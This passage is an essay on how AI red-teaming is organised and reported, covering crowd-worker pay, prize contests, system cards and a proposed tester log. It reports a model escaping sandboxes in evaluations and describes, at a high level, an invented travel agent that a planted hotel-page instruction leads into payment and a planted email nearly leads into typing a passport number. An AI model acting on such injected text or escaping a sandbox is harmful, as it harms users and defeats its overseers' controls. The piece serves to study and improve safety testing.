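Crowd workers do short paid tasks on online platforms such as Prolific, often for someone they never meet. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design such tasks, 22 in the United States and 16 in industry. Nine had designed tasks in which workers write hostile prompts.

The designers had no shared standard for warning workers about disturbing material. One assumed that people who use the internet had already seen such material. Another gave only a general warning about "sensitive or controversial material", while a third named hate speech and explained why it might be distressing. Many saw a trade-off between warning workers and getting good data, partly because a frank warning might deter workers or change how they approached the task.

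One designer's experience suggests the opposite. After failing to warn workers adequately, this designer received more short, vague responses. Such responses would be weak attacks in a red-teaming task, so a warning could improve the test. But the designer inferred the workers' reasons from their responses.

How workers are paid can have a similar effect. One designer told workers that quitting halfway would not affect them negatively, but those who quit lost their pay. Suppose a task pays $6 for ten attacks on a chatbot, and a worker who has succeeded in three of seven attempts becomes too upset to continue. She can leave with nothing, or type three harmless prompts and collect the $6. Typing the prompts lowers her attack success rate from 43% to 30%, which makes the chatbot look safer. Paying 60 cents per attack would remove most of the incentive to do this.

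*Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) is based on individual design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and three platform representatives. The groups had different expectations about how to communicate risk, including how specific a warning should be and how much control workers and designers should have, so clearer wording alone probably won't resolve their differences.

### Pay, secrecy and freedom to explore

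Red-teamers employed on different terms typically have different reasons to stop testing, speak up or pursue an odd result, though individual jobs vary.

| Tester | Pay | Secrecy | Freedom to explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Salary | Often a non-disclosure agreement | Good access and time to learn the system, but a manager can set or halt the work |
| Contractor or outside expert | Fees, or sometimes only credits and prestige | Usually a non-disclosure agreement | The client agrees the scope and access |
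| Crowd worker | A small payment per task, sometimes lost on quitting | May learn little about the task in advance | Can leave, but has to follow the task to be paid |
| Contestant | Prizes for successful attacks | Depends on the contest | Chooses when to take part, within the organisers' scenarios |
| Volunteer or hobbyist | None, apart from reputation | Usually free to publish, unless an event's rules forbid it | Can follow any idea, but usually without inside access |

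An employee can see a filter's settings and ask the engineer who wrote them what they do. A hobbyist may never find out which part of the system caused a strange reply, but can spend a weekend on it and post the result, whereas an employee may be unable to tell anyone outside the company that it ignored a problem.

Contractors depend on clients who may not like the test results. If a client rules out testing the payment system, the tester has to argue with the person who pays him or test something else. Outside experts have less to lose if they don't depend on the fee, but Gillespie and colleagues note that AI companies may reward them with prestige, credits for using a model or job opportunities. An expert who hopes for a job has much the same incentive as an intern.

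Secrecy also makes it harder for testers to learn from each other. Two contractors bound by non-disclosure agreements can each waste a week on the same dead end. Testers who share prompts can end up with the same habits, so secrecy might preserve some variety in how people attack a model, but that is a poor reason to stop them from discussing their working conditions. Pendse and colleagues suggest that non-disclosure agreements may not cover testers' emotional experiences. They propose that testers from different companies meet to discuss them, perhaps through a professional body modelled on an actors' union.

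### What a $300,000 contest rewards

Contest organisers can pay for results without managing testers' daily work. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition that opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants try to take control of an agent through indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

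The prize money directs a lot of effort at one kind of failure, indirect prompt injection. If the contest drew 464 participants, as Dziemian and colleagues' did, the pool would come to about $650 each, although contests rarely divide money equally. Indirect prompt injection is a serious danger, so the sponsors have good reason to pay people to look for it. But a contestant has no financial reason to report other failures, such as an agent booking the wrong hotel for an ordinary customer.

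Prizes can also encourage people to repeat what works. Suppose a contestant can spend two hours adapting a known attack, with a 50% chance of winning $200, or eight hours looking for a new kind of attack, with a 10% chance of winning $1,000. Adapting the known attack earns $50 an hour on average, while looking for a new one earns $12.50. The organisers would have to raise the prize for the new attack to $4,000 to make the two pay the same. They could also pay less for near-copies, but judges would then have to decide what counts as a copy.

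Changing the scenarios each week should limit the reuse of old attacks, since they may not suit the new task. It also rewards speed, so a contestant with only a few days has little reason to investigate an agent that fails once in 200 runs. Contestants do have to watch for some behaviour outside the target, because Gray Swan requires a person to operate each agent and bars anyone who ignores one that starts doing things it shouldn't.

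Money doesn't guarantee a wide range of contestants either. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were now able and willing to test frontier models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling chatbots. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If fewer lawyers take part, contestants will probably have fewer ideas about how an agent could mishandle a contract or a court deadline. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could still become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new platform has beginners' challenges and training certificates.

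For some contestants, the most valuable prize may be paid work. Gray Swan can invite its top performers to join real testing projects. It also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards. Contestants in these must sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public may hear less from the most successful testers than from anyone else.

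## Which choices the reports leave out

From the travel company's report, its engineers learned about the €38 payment and got one reassuring line about the inbox. Red-teamers and their managers make many choices that a list of findings doesn't reveal:

- which harms or components the organiser considered and left out of the brief;
- where a tester started, and why;
- which steps in the agent's run nobody probed;
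- which leads a tester dropped, and how often she had repeated them;
- why she stopped, whether for lack of time, a manager's hint or distress;
- which results somebody rejected as findings, and who rejected them;
- which logs nobody read.

Nobody seems to have counted how often real reports omit each of these choices. Engineers can manage without knowing why a tester began with the inbox. But if they can't tell what she tested from what she skipped, they may assume the fare jump caused no problems because the report doesn't mention it. Even a true statement about failed attempts can mislead them, because she sent ten of her eleven emails only once, which is too few tries to rule any of them out.

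### What practitioners want in a report

The 17 practitioners Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed agreed that a red-team report should include the threat model, details of the method, the harms testers elicited, and information that helps someone fix them. Ji and Shea-Blymyer think reporting is inconsistent because the work is qualitative and depends heavily on context. As a result, testers often don't produce the information others need to improve the practice.

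The study also found that the threat model and the organisational context are the main influences on an exercise, but only the threat model is on the list of four things to report. A tester could therefore cover all four without mentioning that she started a week before launch or that her boss wanted the defenders to win. The practitioners may have counted such facts as details of the method, but a tester would need some courage to include them in a report her boss will read.

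The list also allows the omissions in the travel example. For the €38 payment, the tester could supply the threat model (a stranger with a web page), the method (ten runs with an instruction on a hotel page), the harm and the page itself. Her report would then meet the standard even if it left out the passport form recorded in her notebook.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey of six exercises, found that organisers followed no common standard. The exercises included Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and the public event at DEF CON. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour from three of the exercises and released the full set of attacks, 38,961 in total, from only one. They usually disclosed costs such as hourly pay when they used crowdworkers, but not when they used experts. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues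 argue that companies and policymakers who offer red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern come close to "security theater".

They proposed a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Organisers would explain why they chose one vulnerability over others, what incentives the participants had, whether there was a time limit, and why they withheld any details. These answers would reveal more about the organisational context than the practitioners' four items do. But the questions are about the exercise as a whole, and none covers testers' failed attempts or why they abandoned them.

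According to the survey, testers in some exercises with a time limit kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. An organiser could answer every question about the team, the time and the instructions without revealing this. To see the pattern, a reader would need the attempts themselves, or at least a count of attempts in each area.

Feffer and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of a brief changes how often automated attacks succeed, so they call an attack success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable". That is too strong for some results. If an agent pays a fraudster in 12 of 100 runs, readers know it can happen, whatever the tester's instructions were. The argument is much more convincing for low rates, because a tester who finds few failures may have had a narrow brief. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise can't certify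 the absence of harms that nobody told the testers to look for. Some of the reports they reviewed mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

### What developers publish

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card that describes how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The table compares what developers disclosed about three tests from late 2026. Details of the first test come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and details of the second come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of the third.

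| | GPT-6 Astra: jailbreaks | Mythos 5.2: escaping a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) | Mythos 5.2: biology exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested | AI attackers, including some that OpenAI had not used in training | Anthropic | 16 participants in each of two scenarios |
| How much | Single prompts, and longer attacks with a set number of attempts | More than 1,800 scenarios | Up to 16 hours |
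| The task | Get harmful help, for example with violence or cyberattacks | Solve problems, most of which required an escape | Produce a report with the model's help |
| What counted | Whether a reply could meaningfully help somebody cause harm | Use of credentials or files outside the sandbox | Graders' scores |
| Attempts that failed | Part of the published rates | 96.9% of scenarios | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

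The biology exercise measures how much a model can help people rather than trying to break it, though CSET calls the line between the two particularly unclear. It is the only one of the three with human participants, and Anthropic acknowledges that teams had significant trouble with the software and tools, which wasn't necessarily the model's fault. Without that detail, a reader might attribute every low score to the model.

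All three tests have a fixed task and a score, so their designers had to make most of the choices in advance and could copy them into the card. Open-ended work by human red-teamers is harder to summarise. In its overview of testing for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many kinds of forbidden request. In the same passage, it describes the human testers' work as "a diverse set of approaches".

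The total number of hours also shows little about how people tested. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak. That could mean 100 people trying the same well-known tricks for ten hours each, or five specialists spending 200 hours each on different ideas. The second would be much better evidence that the safeguards work.

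Developers do explain some of their choices. OpenAI retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models scored too high for the results to be informative. In a test of how well models run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated targets instead of people.

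These are reasons for keeping, dropping or discounting a whole test. None of the passages explains why an individual tester abandoned an approach, and a card that summarises months of work by many people is a poor place for that detail. Developers would first have to record it somewhere else.

### A log for the travel agent

The travel-agent tester could have kept a short log and added a line whenever she changed her approach. This invented example covers her two days:

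| Time | Branch point | Reason for choosing it | Result | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9:00 | Agent reads the inbox | Planted emails worked on earlier jobs and are quick to make | Ignored ten different emails | Wanted to try a new disguise |
| Day 1, 11:30 | Agent reads an email about a change of venue | Hunch | Typed the passport number into a form but didn't send it; nothing in two repeats | Web pages still untested |
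| Day 2, 9:30 | Agent reads the hotel page | In the brief, and the fake page was ready | Paid €38 for an extra in two of ten runs | Enough to report |
| Day 2, 12:00 | Agent chooses a fare | Noticed it while reading the hotel logs | Bought a non-refundable ticket, though the dates might change | No category in the brief |
| Day 2, 14:00 | Between search and payment | Wanted to raise the fare | Not tried | Time to write the report |

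The second line would matter most to the engineers, who could replay that step to see how often the agent gives away the passport number. The product team would learn from the last two lines what to add to the next brief.

At three minutes a line, the log would take about 15 minutes, which is less than 2% of a 16-hour test and roughly as long as one run of the agent. If the interruptions also hurt her concentration, she might lose half an hour in total. These are guesses, since nobody seems to have timed red-teamers keeping such a log. Writing a line for each of her 23 runs would take more than an hour, so it makes sense to write one only when she changes direction. The software could fill in the time and the agent's actions from the trajectory, and she would add the two reasons.

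If she ran a thousand copies of the agent overnight, she could write one line for the whole batch, as long as it covered why she chose those instructions and which logs she read.

Companies could introduce this without waiting for a common standard. OpenAI says that when it plans a campaign with outside red-teamers, it decides the scope, the team, the models testers can use and the format of their final reports. A company that already gives testers a template can add two columns to it.

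### Objections

A detailed log could help an attacker. Anyone who read the travel agent's log would learn that an email about a change of venue had nearly worked and that nobody had tested a sudden fare increase. Dropped leads are especially sensitive, because a company that never accepted them as findings has probably not fixed them. As a precaution, Feffer and colleagues cut the working steps from a reply about making ricin in their 2026 experiment, and they share the full set of attacks only on request, with researchers and with safety teams at the affected developers. CSET, whose December 2024 workshop brought together people from companies, universities and government, also accepts that publishing how a company looks for vulnerabilities carries a security risk. This risk is a strong reason not to publish a raw log, but it doesn't apply to a copy that stays with the engineers.

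Lawyers might object even to that copy. If a customer's passport number leaked a year later, her lawyer could ask for the log and show that the company had watched its agent fill in the form. A manager who foresees this may tell testers to record only confirmed failures. CSET discusses making AI companies liable for harm to encourage better testing, but warns that liability may not increase transparency, since companies don't have to disclose how they test. Liability could even discourage them from keeping records. Companies are most at risk if they record a lead and then ignore it, but a log would help their defence if it also showed that somebody had followed up the lead and fixed the problem.

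Openness can also make a careful company look worse. The Technology Coalition, an industry group for online child safety, warns that a higher number of harmful outputs may only mean that a company tested more or got better at detecting them. Similarly, a company that lists 40 dropped leads will look less safe than one that lists none, unless readers realise that the second may not have kept a list. Regulators could make this worse by ranking companies on such numbers.

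Testers may care more about who reads a log than about the few minutes it takes to write. A tester who worries that her manager will see an hourly record of dead ends may choose probes she can easily justify over odd ones that might find something new. Some reasons for stopping are also risky to write down. The tester in *Organization Matters* whose boss hinted that the blue team should win would probably not have logged that as his reason, and someone who stopped because the material upset her may not want that on file. Fixed options such as "told to stop" and "personal reasons" would make it a little easier to be honest, though a manager could still work out who chose them.

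The last objection is that testers may invent respectable reasons because they feel pressure to fill an empty box. This is a bigger problem for their reasons for choosing a probe than for their reasons for stopping, which they are more likely to have had in mind at the time. For the change of venue, "hunch" is a better entry than an invented theory. If testers found the reasons too hard to give, the log could omit them and still show where testers went, how often they tried and what they never reached.

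### Sharing part of the record

Most of the damage in the travel example happened inside the company, so the easiest remedy is to give the log to the engineers and the product team. This doesn't require publishing the log, so it gives outsiders nothing to misuse, but it also doesn't help customers or regulators who want to judge the testing for themselves.

Feffer and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies that can't publish their instructions should describe them by type, using the thirteen dimensions from the researchers' review. For example, the travel company could disclose that its instructions covered security, gave no examples and allowed two days. Readers outside the company could then see that its success rate isn't comparable with one from a two-week test by specialists.

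But a description by type can leave out the most important detail. If the company had used the narrow brief, "Defines harm: yes" would be accurate, but readers would not know that the definition excluded payments within the customer's limit, such as the €38 payment. Companies should therefore publish their full rule for what counts as a finding, which would usually give an attacker little help.

Organisers of a later DEF CON contest did set out such a rule. According to CSET, they defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the developer's description of the model. Contestants also had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. Readers who know this rule can see that the contest would have rejected a one-off like the passport form, and won't read too much into its absence from the results.

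Companies could also publish more after they have fixed a problem. This works well for quick fixes, but badly for design flaws that take months to repair and for weaknesses that other companies' agents share. The 2024 question bank asks organisers to justify any details they withhold or delay, which would at least make it harder to postpone publication indefinitely.

Another option is to show the full log only to an outside auditor who has promised to keep it confidential. Developers already let outsiders test their models before release. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2. But an auditor would need access to the developer's records of its own tests as well as to the model.

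With that access, an auditor could pick ten dropped leads at random, rerun each one 50 times and publish how many turned into failures. If three did, the public would know that the company's testers were giving up too early, but wouldn't learn how to attack the agent. The reruns would also check the testers' judgment better than any explanation they logged. The public would have to trust the auditor, though, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

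An audit would also do little for red-teamers at other companies, who could waste time repeating approaches that had already failed elsewhere. CSET distinguishes between transparency that lets outsiders assess an exercise and transparency that helps people agree on good practice for common tests. For the second kind, it suggests that a standards body such as NIST collect and publish best practices. Such a body could also collect testers' reasons for stopping, with company names and the wording of attacks removed. If testers at a dozen companies kept dropping planted emails after two or three repeats, NIST could estimate how many failures they were missing and recommend more repeats.
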